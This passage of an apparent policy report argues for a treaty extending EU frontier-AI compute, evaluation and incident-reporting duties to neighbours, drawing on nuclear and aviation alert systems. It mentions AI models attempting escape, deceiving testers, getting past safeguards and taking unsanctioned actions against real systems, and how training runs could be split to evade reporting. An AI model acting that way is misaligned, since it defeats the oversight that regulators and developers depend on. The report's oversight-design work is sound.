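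The number of reports doesn't show how reliably a country reports incidents either. A low number may mean that its airlines are safe or that staff are afraid to report, and a sudden increase often means that staff have become more willing to report. A better test would compare countries by reports per flight for events that should be about equally common everywhere, such as bird strikes. An AI regulator that received no incident reports from a neighbour for a year would find it just as hard to tell whether there had been no incidents or they had gone unreported.

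### ECURIE and the false alarm at Krško

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union stayed silent until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant two days later. The EU's predecessor responded in 1987 with a decision on early warning, which is carried out through the ECURIE alert system. A government that decides to take measures to protect its population in a radiological emergency must promptly notify the Commission. The Commission checks that the message is authentic and forwards it to every member's contact point, which is staffed day and night.

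*International data and information exchange in Europe* (De Cort, de Vries and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Commission kept the system ready. Software tested the connection to each country daily. The Commission checked several times a year, without warning, whether the contact points answered, and it simulated a full accident once a year. Regular tests matter for a system that may go decades without a real emergency.

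In 2011 the members were the 27 EU countries of the time plus Switzerland, Croatia and North Macedonia. The general agreement for non-members dates from January 2003 but entered into force only in April 2016, according to Gaois, an Irish terminology database. The Parliament of Montenegro's *Ukaz o proglasenju Zakona o potvrdjivanju Sporazuma* (2017) records that country's ratification the following March. Croatia and North Macedonia were apparently receiving alerts years before the agreement took effect, which suggests that governments will share warnings before the legal process is complete, at least when sharing is no burden to them.

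The system's best-known alert was a mistake. Staff at the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia detected a cooling-water leak at 15:07 on 4 June 2008 (Dalton, 2008, *Provisional Level 0 INES Rating For Incident At Slovenia's Krsko*). The European Commission received Slovenia's message two and a half hours later, at 17:38, and alerted all 27 EU members (European Commission, 2008). No radiation had escaped, and the Slovenian authorities provisionally rated the event at level 0, meaning no safety significance.

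World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* reported that Slovenia had apparently sent the Commission the wrong form, and that the alert was the first to go EU-wide since the system began. Bellona (2008), an environmental organisation, reported instead that the Commission received the correct form, but that an unclear earlier warning left Austria, Croatia and Hungary uninformed for some hours. An EU spokesman told DW's *Nuclear Alert* (2008) that countries used the system frequently, but that the Commission seldom considered a warning serious enough to forward to everyone.

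Germany's environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said of the false alarm that he preferred an unnecessary alert to too few. His Austrian colleague, Josef Pröll, said it put the reliability of Slovenia's alarm system in serious doubt. Gabriel was right about a single mistake, but Pröll's worry would become more serious if false alarms were common, because officials would stop reacting to alerts.

ECURIE has no inspectors, and no penalties of its own for a government that fails to report an accident. It relies on a companion network, EURDEP, which in 2011 collected readings from about 4,400 radiation stations in 35 countries, most of them hourly. Countries outside ECURIE take part in EURDEP through a memorandum and a gentlemen's agreement to keep sending data during an emergency. Most of the readings are public, but only nominated authorities and international organisations can log in to the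 alert platform, according to the European Commission's *European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE)*.

A large release is hard to hide from so many instruments. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that no government had reported. European scientists later concluded that it had most likely come from a nuclear site in the southern Urals, which Russia denied. Monitoring could not force an admission from Russia, but its neighbours knew that a release had happened and roughly where.

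Common data formats also proved important. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, so little radioactivity reached Europe that only air filter measurements could detect it. About twelve countries sent these measurements in the network's standard format. Another 17 used other formats, and De Cort and colleagues report that staff had to convert some of this data by hand. The Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency have since agreed on one format for emergency messages, so that a country can send the same report to both.

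The EU also funded a project on exchanging radiation data with all six Western Balkan partners, which it completed in June 2025, according to the European Commission's *EXTRA-EURDEP WB Press Release* (2025). Serbia and Kosovo again took part in the same technical work.

### What makes cross-border reporting work

All these arrangements specify in advance what counts as a reportable event. Grids use percentages of lost demand, aviation uses a list, and ECURIE uses a government's decision to protect its population. ECURIE's trigger is clear but comes late, because a government must first recognise the danger. The Krško leak did not meet it. The platform also accepts urgent messages about other events with possible radiological consequences, but sending them is optional.

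All sides have to trust the body that receives the information. ENTSO-E's panel gained that trust by including the affected operators and leaving liability out of its work, while aviation investigators gained it by being independent of everyone involved. A panel of insiders gets expertise and cooperation but may protect its members, whereas an outside investigator needs legal powers and its own experts.

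Every participant also has to gain from the data. A country that sends its radiation readings to EURDEP receives everyone else's, and an airline learns from failures on aircraft it also flies. Neighbours do not need a common political aim to benefit, as the cooperation between Serbia and Kosovo shows. This mutual benefit is probably why incident reporting has caused much less conflict than border capacity, where one side's gain could look like the other's loss.

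Some accidents are easier for a country to hide than others. Neighbours can measure voltage and radiation for themselves. During the 2024 blackout, for example, Italy's grid operator called its counterpart in Montenegro to report that the undersea cable between them had tripped. But an aviation near miss may be known only to two crews and a controller, so the law has to protect witnesses who report it.

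### Where AI incidents differ

Most AI incidents resemble a near miss more than a blackout. Hugging Face could at least notice when OpenAI's models broke in. But if a model tries to escape and fails, or deceives the people testing it, the only record may be in the developer's own logs, and no foreign authority has an instrument that would detect the incident.

Staff are therefore an important source of information. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But an engineer who sees a model get past a safeguard may not know whether anyone has broken the law, especially while lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing. Aviation's rule is better for this purpose because it protects people who report an event, whether or not it was a breach.

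AI also lacks a clear definition of a reportable event. On a grid, a power cut of 51% is above the threshold, and anyone can check the figure. The Act's definition depends mostly on harm, and the Code's deadlines start only when the company learns that its model was involved, which may take weeks. A more useful trigger would be something engineers can observe, such as a model using a password nobody gave it.

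Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI than in the other fields. Grid operators mostly have a monopoly in their own territory, so a frank report loses them little business. Airlines compete, but a report on a bird strike seldom reveals anything useful to a rival. A thorough account of how a frontier model escaped could reveal to competitors what the model can do and how its developer trains it, and could help criminals repeat the attack. ECURIE's combination of restricted alerts and public radiation readings is a possible answer. Authorities could exchange the technical details among themselves and publish only that an incident occurred, what harm it did and which company was responsible.

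The companies' disclosures in 2026 show that secrecy does not always prevail, but outsiders can't tell how many incidents they kept to themselves.

The benefit would be less equal as well. Countries such as Norway and Albania have no leading frontier developers whose failures they could report, so at first they would mostly receive warnings. They could still contribute reports from victims. If a model attacks a hospital in Tirana and a bank in Oslo on the same day, each national agency may see an ordinary intrusion, and only a shared database would link the two attacks. Victims would therefore have to report attacks even when they don't know an AI was responsible.

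A final difficulty is that the AI Office receives incident reports from the same companies it supervises. In aviation, independent investigators look for the causes of an accident, and other authorities decide on penalties. A company reporting to the AI Office will have its lawyers review each report with a fine in mind. The threat of fines is still necessary, since otherwise a company could simply not report. Aviation law addresses this problem by punishing a failure to report while limiting how authorities can use the report's contents. An AI reporting clause could do the same, as long as it did not protect a developer that had knowingly ignored the danger.

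## Which neighbours would accept binding AI rules

In most of the EU's neighbourhood, the countries most willing to adopt EU law host the least frontier AI. Albania could report attacks on its hospitals, but it has no frontier laboratory to inspect. The United Kingdom has a large one, but its government has shown no interest in adopting EU AI rules. Norway is the main exception, with a large data centre at Narvik and a government that wants to adopt the AI Act.

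| | Frontier AI on its territory | Ties to EU law | Position on AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate countries | No leading developer, little computing power | Must adopt all of it to join the EU | Will take over the AI Act on accession |
| Switzerland | Research offices of American developers, a large public supercomputer | Has agreed to follow changes in several sectors, if parliament and probably voters approve | Prefers the Council of Europe's convention |
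| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, offices of other developers, a government testing institute | Has agreed in principle to follow changes on food and carbon trading | Wants international principles before its own AI law |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as hosting a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there has trained a model above 10^26 operations. By that test, neither Switzerland nor the UK hosts one. The test suits a study of states that cannot license or tax the companies whose models they use, but it is too strict for a treaty about inspections. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, works from London, and British officials with the right powers could enter its offices whoever owns the company. The AI Act's threshold is also ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

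### Candidate countries

A country that joins the EU must apply all EU law from the first day, apart from any delays that its accession treaty allows. If Montenegro joined, the AI Act would apply there as it does in France. The AI Office would supervise any frontier developer there directly, so Montenegro wouldn't need its own experts in evaluating frontier models. It would still need authorities for the rest of the Act, such as the rules on high-risk systems.

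Before accession, the duty is much weaker. Association agreements with the EU commit the western Balkan countries, Moldova and Ukraine to bring their laws gradually closer to EU law, but set no date for aligning with the AI Act. None of these countries seems to have passed a law with duties for frontier developers. Ukraine's digital ministry announced in 2023 that it would first offer companies voluntary tools and later propose a law modelled on the AI Act. In 2024, Serbia's government appointed a group to draft an AI law. Moldova and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature that September, and Ukraine signed in 2025.

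Waiting has advantages. A government that had copied the AI Act in 2025 would already have had to revise its copy, and the frontier duties would have applied to nobody, since no developer in these countries is near the Act's threshold.

Adopting rules is easier than backing them with meaningful penalties. Serbia's 2018 data protection law follows the EU's GDPR closely, but its highest fine is 2 million dinars, about €17,000, while the GDPR allows €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Serbia's maximum is about what it costs to rent ten thousand chips for one hour at two dollars each. AI penalties on that scale would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

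These countries' ability to supervise AI is harder to judge. Schwab and colleagues left them out of their sample, and the Energy Community's record is only a rough guide. Its Secretariat blames a shortage of trained officials for many delays, and AI regulators would have to recruit from a smaller pool of specialists, who can earn far more at companies.

A treaty might also come too late for the most eager candidates. Montenegro hopes to join the EU in 2028. If a treaty took three years to negotiate and ratify, Montenegro would be subject to the whole AI Act before the treaty took effect. Serbia, North Macedonia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which have no accession roadmap, could be bound by the treaty for much longer. But if the prospect of accession works as an incentive here, as it partly did in energy, they also have less reason to do what the EU asks.

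The EU can offer its neighbours computing power. In October 2025 its supercomputing programme chose Moldova, North Macedonia and Serbia, among others, to host centres that give local companies and researchers remote access to its AI computers. Countries with little computing power of their own might accept supervision in return for more access, and the EU could withhold it if they didn't comply. The programme also chose Switzerland and the UK, but they need the access less.

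An AI treaty with the candidate countries would mainly be a precaution. It would stop a developer from moving a training run to a neighbour without rules, and it would let officials learn the AI Act before they had to apply it. Both benefits are worth having, though neither would have helped with the incidents of 2026.

### Switzerland

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have research offices in Zurich. Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, has more than 10,000 Nvidia processors. Two Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, an open model released in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb from the first section, that took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the AI Act's threshold. A successor twice the size, trained on the same data, would exceed it.

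Switzerland isn't in the EEA and deals with the EU through more than a hundred separate agreements. Most of these don't update automatically, which the EU has long wanted to change. Switzerland broke off talks on an earlier solution in May 2021. The EU then stopped updating its recognition of Swiss medical devices and shut Swiss researchers out of much of its research programme.

Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a new package in December 2024. They signed it in March 2026, and the Swiss government sent it to parliament the same month. Swiss voters will probably make the final decision, in 2027 at the earliest. The package would apply dynamic alignment to the existing agreements on air and land transport, the free movement of people and the recognition of product certificates. It would also add agreements on electricity, food safety and health. In return for its access to the single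 market, Switzerland would pay 350 million francs a year from 2030 to 2036, mostly for projects in poorer EU members.

Swiss experts would help to draft new EU rules in these fields but would have no vote. A joint committee would then add each act to the agreement concerned, and Switzerland would have time to hold a referendum. If it refused an act, or the two sides disagreed about what one meant, they would go through these steps:

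1. The joint committee looks for a solution.
2. If it finds none, either side can take the dispute to an arbitration panel, to which each side appoints the same number of arbitrators.
3. If the case turns on the meaning of a concept from EU law, and the panel needs the answer to decide, it asks the EU's Court of Justice. The Court's interpretation binds the panel, but the panel decides the case.
4. If the losing side doesn't comply, the other can take compensatory measures, in the same agreement or in another agreement on the single market.
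5. The losing side can ask the panel to check whether these measures are proportionate.

The Swiss rules respect the limits in the Court of Justice's opinions on the EEA and the aviation area, because only the Court interprets EU law and its answers are binding. They also let Switzerland refuse, with known consequences. The EEA's threat of suspension covers only related law, but the Swiss rules would let the EU respond in a different field. If an AI treaty used them and Switzerland refused to let inspectors into a data centre, the EU could, for example, stop recognising some Swiss product certificates. An arbitration panel would ensure that the response wasn't excessive. This is probably the best enforcement clause any neighbour has agreed to.

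Switzerland hasn't agreed to it for AI, however. The package doesn't include the AI Act. Some of the Act's product rules may still reach Switzerland through the agreement on certificates, which covers machinery and medical devices, but the rules on frontier models have no similar route.

In February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention, to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible, and not to copy the AI Act. It asked for a draft by the end of 2026. It chose this approach partly to keep Switzerland attractive to AI companies. So far the result is very light regulation. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas and found that Switzerland had some on prohibited uses, but none on risk assessment, model evaluation or incident reporting. Switzerland was also one of only three jurisdictions, with Peru and South Africa,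 that had no legal or policy definition of general-purpose AI.

A Swiss official could defend this by arguing that Switzerland gets much of the benefit of the AI Act without signing anything. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument by Iradukunda (2025) that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that companies won't build a different model for each market. If so, the chatbot in Zurich has passed the same tests as the one in Paris. Christoph (2026), whom they also cite, objects that even if the model is the same, a company can send its full risk assessment to Brussels and very little to Bern. Both are probably right. Switzerland gets the tested model without a treaty, but an AI treaty could also give it a right to the test results and incident reports.

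### The United Kingdom

Britain matters more to an AI treaty than all the other neighbours combined. Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have large offices there. Most of the chips that train their models are elsewhere, mainly in the United States, so inspectors in London would find researchers, code and test records more often than training clusters.

Britain also has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, usually with their developers' agreement. The institute reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025, over twice as many people as work on AI safety at the AI Office. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace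 human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

But the institute can't order a company to change anything. Britain has many duties to monitor AI but few to act on what it learns. Of the risk assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 46% put the duty on a public authority instead of a company, and the UK alone had a third of these. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

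#### Food and carbon, but not AI

Britain left the EU partly to stop following its rules, but has since agreed to follow some of them again. At a summit in May 2025, the two sides agreed in principle on a common food safety area and on linking their carbon markets. The terms for both resemble Switzerland's. Britain would follow changes in EU law without a vote, an arbitration panel would settle disputes, and the Court of Justice would have the final word on EU law.

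In return, the food deal would remove most certificates and border checks for British exporters, and linking the carbon markets would open the way to an exemption from the EU's carbon charge on imports. The AI market is already open, so a British minister defending the loss of control under binding AI rules could not point to easier trade as a benefit.

Expertise is a further obstacle. On food, Britain follows a larger regulator with long experience, but on frontier AI it would follow an EU office with fewer specialists than its own institute. Ministers would reasonably ask why the EU should not adopt British rules in return. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement. Adopting the EU's rules would make that role harder to play with Washington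 and Beijing.

#### Principles first, a law later

Burnham set out the plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in;
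- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. It will also offer its expertise to other countries. The target for a deal is the November 2027 summit, though Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

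A British AI law would come afterwards. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has not given a timetable for a bill. In September 2026 parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive law with stronger independent oversight. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. This addresses the committee's request for AI in medicine or banking, where such regulators exist, but nobody in Britain has the job of approving or stopping a frontier model.

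A cybersecurity bill now before parliament would partly cover incident reporting. It would bring data centres under British cybersecurity rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which is stricter than the EU Code's two-day deadline for the most serious incidents. But the duty falls on the victim of an attack, so a developer whose model had carried one out from a test in London would not have to report it under this rule.

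Burnham is asking other governments to secure quick incident reports that British law doesn't yet require from developers in London. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps of this kind at home without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. If Britain legislated alone, it might have to rewrite the law after the summit, and companies might move work abroad in the meantime, which is a reason to agree on principles first. But a short British law on incident reports would close the gap and make it easier to judge whether the Compact was serious.

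### What the looser agreements require

Switzerland and Britain both prefer agreements that leave them more freedom than the AI Act. The table covers the four main ones as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Status | What it asks of frontier developers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Nothing aimed at general-purpose models | Each state, under its own law |
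| Paris Call | Signed in November 2026, open to more signatories | Disclosure, means of shutting models down, some outside evaluation | Nobody |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for November 2027 | Openness, quick incident reports, independent checks | Undecided |
| Technology Stability Board | Proposed by Canada | Undecided | Undecided |

#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention is the only one of the four that would be a binding treaty. It enters into force after five ratifications, including three by member states.

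Parties would have to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. Article 16 requires them to adopt measures for identifying and reducing risks. They must apply the convention's obligations to their own authorities, but for private companies they may choose between those obligations and "other appropriate measures". A conference of the parties would discuss how the convention is working, but it would have no inspectors and couldn't impose penalties.

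Schwab and colleagues left the convention out of their count because it defines AI systems in general and mentions neither loss of control nor help with weapons of mass destruction. Eight jurisdictions in their sample had negotiated or signed it, but they took on no duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so. Switzerland chose the convention over the AI Act, so it will have no specific rules for frontier developers unless its parliament adds some.

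The convention handles testing better than the AI Act does. Both exempt research before release, but the convention's exemption doesn't apply when testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention would probably cover a test in which a model broke into a hospital's network, but it wouldn't require anyone to report the break-in.

#### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list included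 Switzerland or the candidate countries. Google was also missing from both, so the Call doesn't cover Britain's largest laboratory, Google DeepMind.

Some of the promises go beyond what the AI Act clearly requires. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models "including during training and internal use", when lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for staff who raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds, which is close to aviation's rule protecting staff who report events. Signatories also see value in sharing incidents and early signs of serious harm, which would include near misses.

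The wording is much softer where a promise would be burdensome. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and apparently judge for themselves when it is. On incident reports, signatories only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian version of the text omits the word.

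The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. The complaint is fair, because a company that broke every promise in the Call would suffer only bad publicity. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the Call also sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

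#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada wants a permanent AI safety body. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was already discussing one with the other G7 countries in September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he said the global tech stability board had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The board also has some support in Europe. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, asked them to back it.

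The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. It brings finance ministries, central banks and regulators together to agree on standards. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but its recommendations have had influence because national regulators wrote many of them into law. An AI board of the same kind would depend on national AI regulators to do the same, and most countries have no AI regulator with power over developers.

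### Wide and weak, or narrow and binding

The main argument for wide agreements is that frontier developers are mostly in the United States and China. A treaty between the EU, Serbia and Switzerland would not bind American or Chinese developers at home. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) makes the same point about the British plan, which it says needs both countries to join. The EU seems to agree, since it is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk, Brussels hopes the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections has improved the pact's chances.

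In September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding AI safety measures (AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026)). They asked for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By early November, about 30 countries, including Norway, Canada and South Africa, had signed what seems to be the same call (Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026)). But signing the call does not bind a country to any rules, and it is easier for countries that have no frontier developer to upset.

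An agreement among many countries can also be strict if it covers very little. At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with rules that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models themselves. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the same meeting for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. A common definition would be useful even without an enforcer, as common data formats were after Fukushima.

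The Energy Community began with two political memoranda, signed in Athens in 2002 and 2003, and became a binding treaty in 2005. Hodes (2026), whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, expects AI rules to develop in a similar way, with voluntary commitments turning into shared assessments and market expectations that work like regulation. The comparison with Athens isn't encouraging, though, because those governments had a common electricity market to build and most hoped to join the EU, while the members of the G20 have no such common aim.

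The record so far also suggests that governments agree more easily on which subjects to cover than on binding rules. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had provisions in at least three of the study's four areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. None of those outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. These governments already have many non-binding provisions, and another round of shared principles would only add to them.

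A binding treaty would fill that gap for the countries that joined. The AI Office cannot use the Paris Call to obtain a log from a server in London, and a future British government could drop the Call without telling anyone. A treaty would give the Office a legal claim to the log, and a government would have to give formal notice to leave. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht's objection that the EU's enforcement against frontier developers is itself politically fragile. If the Commission gives way under American pressure, the EU's neighbours would be bound by rules that the EU doesn't apply. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence against this objection, but it hasn't yet fined anyone.

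The more serious weakness is that a binding treaty without Britain would bring only a modest gain for years of negotiation. It would cover Norway's data centres, Zurich's research offices and several countries that expect to adopt the AI Act anyway. Britain would add one of the world's leading developers and the institute with perhaps the best public record of testing frontier models. The EU therefore has good reason to offer Britain more than the usual terms for a neighbour, including a real part in writing the evaluation methods.

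Britain is unlikely to accept all of Chapter V soon on any terms, but it might accept a binding duty to exchange incident reports. Burnham's second guardrail calls for quick reports from developers, and the Paris Call, which Britain signed, favours sharing them between governments. The duty could be mutual, so Britain would receive the AI Office's warnings as well as send its own, and British ministers wouldn't have to accept the EU's view of which models are safe. Switzerland would get incident reports that it can't demand today, and the candidate countries could join before accession.

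## Writing compute, evaluation and incident-reporting duties into a treaty

A duty to exchange incident reports would be the easiest part of an AI treaty to agree on, but it would alert authorities to a dangerous model only after something had gone wrong. To identify dangerous models earlier, authorities also need to know who is training large models and how those models perform in tests. Nobody seems to have published a plan for a treaty community with compute, evaluation and incident-reporting duties, though a few proposals come fairly close.

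### Published proposals

In October 2016 the European Commission met ministers from Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine to plan a "Digital Community". The name recalls the Energy Community, but EUbusiness' *EU to extend digital partnership to eastern neighbours* (2016) describes networks of officials who would share good practice and write roadmaps for 2017 to 2019, so a government that lost interest could have stopped attending.

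Digital rights researchers in the western Balkans have suggested that Serbia and Montenegro could join the EU's Digital Single Market, partly because the two countries can hardly enforce rules against the largest technology companies without help from European institutions (Share Foundation, *Digital Governance in the EU and Beyond*, 2025).

*Transposing the EU Digital Acquis* (Krivokapić and Muftić, 2026) makes the closest proposal, which is for the EU to sign an agreement with each western Balkan country on digital law, including AI governance. Each agreement would include dynamic alignment, monitoring and the possibility of suspending benefits, which are most of the parts of a treaty community. The model is the Commission's plan for separate agreements on mobile roaming. Separate agreements would let Montenegro go ahead without waiting for Bosnia. But the neighbours would then owe duties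 only to the EU, so Serbia might have to warn the EU, but not Bosnia, about an escaped model.

Krivokapić and Muftić advise candidate countries against duplicating the Commission's supervision of frontier developers, which would extend to those countries on accession anyway. This is sensible for Montenegro, but it leaves the gap open for countries that may wait ten years or never join.

Most other treaty proposals are global. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, cites proposals for a framework convention and for a multinational consortium to build advanced AI. The clauses below are therefore built from the records of existing treaties.

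### Whom the treaty would bind

The AI Act covers foreign developers when they supply the EU market. A treaty could instead cover any company that trains, hosts or tests a general-purpose model on a party's territory, whether or not the model is on sale. This would bring in unreleased models, which a treaty that copied the Act would leave out.

The duties would have to apply inside the EU as well. If only the neighbours' data centres had to report their customers, a developer could move from Narvik to northern Sweden to avoid the rule. The EU would need new legislation to impose the duties on its own members, and the neighbours could reasonably refuse to adopt them before the EU does.

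Orders to companies could follow the EEA's model for finance. The AI Office would draft them, a treaty authority set up by the neighbours would adopt them, and appeals would go to the neighbours' own court.

### The compute clause

> A developer notifies the treaty authority and the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass 10^25 operations. A data centre operator reports, within three days, any customer that has used more than a million chip-hours in the past 90 days.

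The developer's duty extends Article 52 of the AI Act to the neighbours and to models that nobody plans to sell. The operator's duty is new. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists usage reports from data centres among possible next steps for national regulation, but none of the treaty communities has anything like them. Norway's register of data centre operators is a start, though it doesn't record what customers do.

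A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Operators usually charge by the chip and the hour, so they already have this figure, but they can't easily see how many operations a customer's program performs. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a million chip-hours is 1.44 × 10^24 operations, about a seventh of the AI Act's threshold. Operators would therefore normally report a run well before it crossed that threshold. Newer chips do more work in an hour, so an annex would have to convert their hours to a common unit.

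The operator often can't tell training from everyday use either. A company that runs a popular chatbot on 100,000 chips would use a million chip-hours in ten hours without training anything. Such customers could register once and update their entry every month, and the authority would ask them what the chips were for.

A developer could also split a training run across several sites. If it rented 800 chips at each of 25 data centres, it would have 20,000 chips in total, but no site would reach a million chip-hours in 43 days. Slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient, but perhaps not impossible. A lower trigger would catch this, but it would also produce many more reports about ordinary customers.

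The treaty authority would compare the two sets of reports and investigate where they disagreed. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum summary of a treaty proposal, lists other sources the authority could use, such as customs and sales records for chips, energy consumption and on-site inspections. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.25 kilowatts, a cluster of 20,000 chips needs 25 megawatts. The local grid company would notice that much demand, but electricity use would not show what the cluster was doing.

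Inspectors need computer logs to find undeclared training runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record every job with its chip-hours, user, chip type, model and data, and that auditors check the records. Their aim is to verify that a company has moved computing power away from making its models more capable, but the same records would also show undeclared training runs. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat and argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to deceive the auditors.

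That would be a good result, but it may not be enough for a large site. If the 6% is a share of all computing power, an audit could miss the work of 6,000 chips at a site with 100,000. Those 6,000 chips would perform 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the AI Act's threshold in 48 days. The treaty would therefore need operator reports and inspections as well as audits.

### The evaluation clause

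> A developer gives testers from the treaty authority and the AI Office the same model access that its own safety staff have. Each party accepts the other's test results as evidence and decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

The Commission's procedural rules already allow the same access that a company's own employees have. The precedent for joint testing again comes from finance, where ESMA's officials may take part in the EFTA Surveillance Authority's investigations.

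The clause requires authorities to accept each other's test results but not each other's conclusions, because the EU's Court of Justice does not let a treaty bind EU institutions to somebody else's reading of EU law. If Swiss testers found that a model could break into a hospital network, the AI Office would have to accept that the model had done so in the test, but it would not have to agree with a Swiss decision that the model was safe enough to release. The developer would still not have to repeat the same test for every authority.

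Switzerland and the EU already recognise each other's certificates for some products, but machines are easier to test than frontier models. Testers can measure whether a lift stops within the required distance, while a model's score on a hacking test can depend on how long it has, which tools it may use and whether the developer has switched off its safeguards. Testers would have to record these conditions and the exact version of the model. Otherwise an authority could pass a model by giving it too little time to complete the test.

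Companies will resist sharing what testers learn. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

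A treaty could set rules for how governments share evaluation files. The testers and the AI Office would see the whole file, while the other parties would receive the result, the test conditions and a note on whether the result depended on withheld evidence. Sending the whole file to every government would give thieves many more places to steal it from.

Some companies may offer this access without a treaty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. The plan goes beyond what most laws require, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and the evaluators would matter most at that point.

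### The incident clause

> A developer must report within two days of learning that its model has entered, or tried to enter, a system without permission, whether or not it caused damage. The treaty authority must send the report to the AI Office and every affected party on the same day. Victims must report serious attacks even if they do not know that an AI was responsible.

The shortest deadline for reporting an incident in the EU's Code of Practice is two days. The clause would also need the protections that aviation gives to staff who report and to the contents of honest reports.

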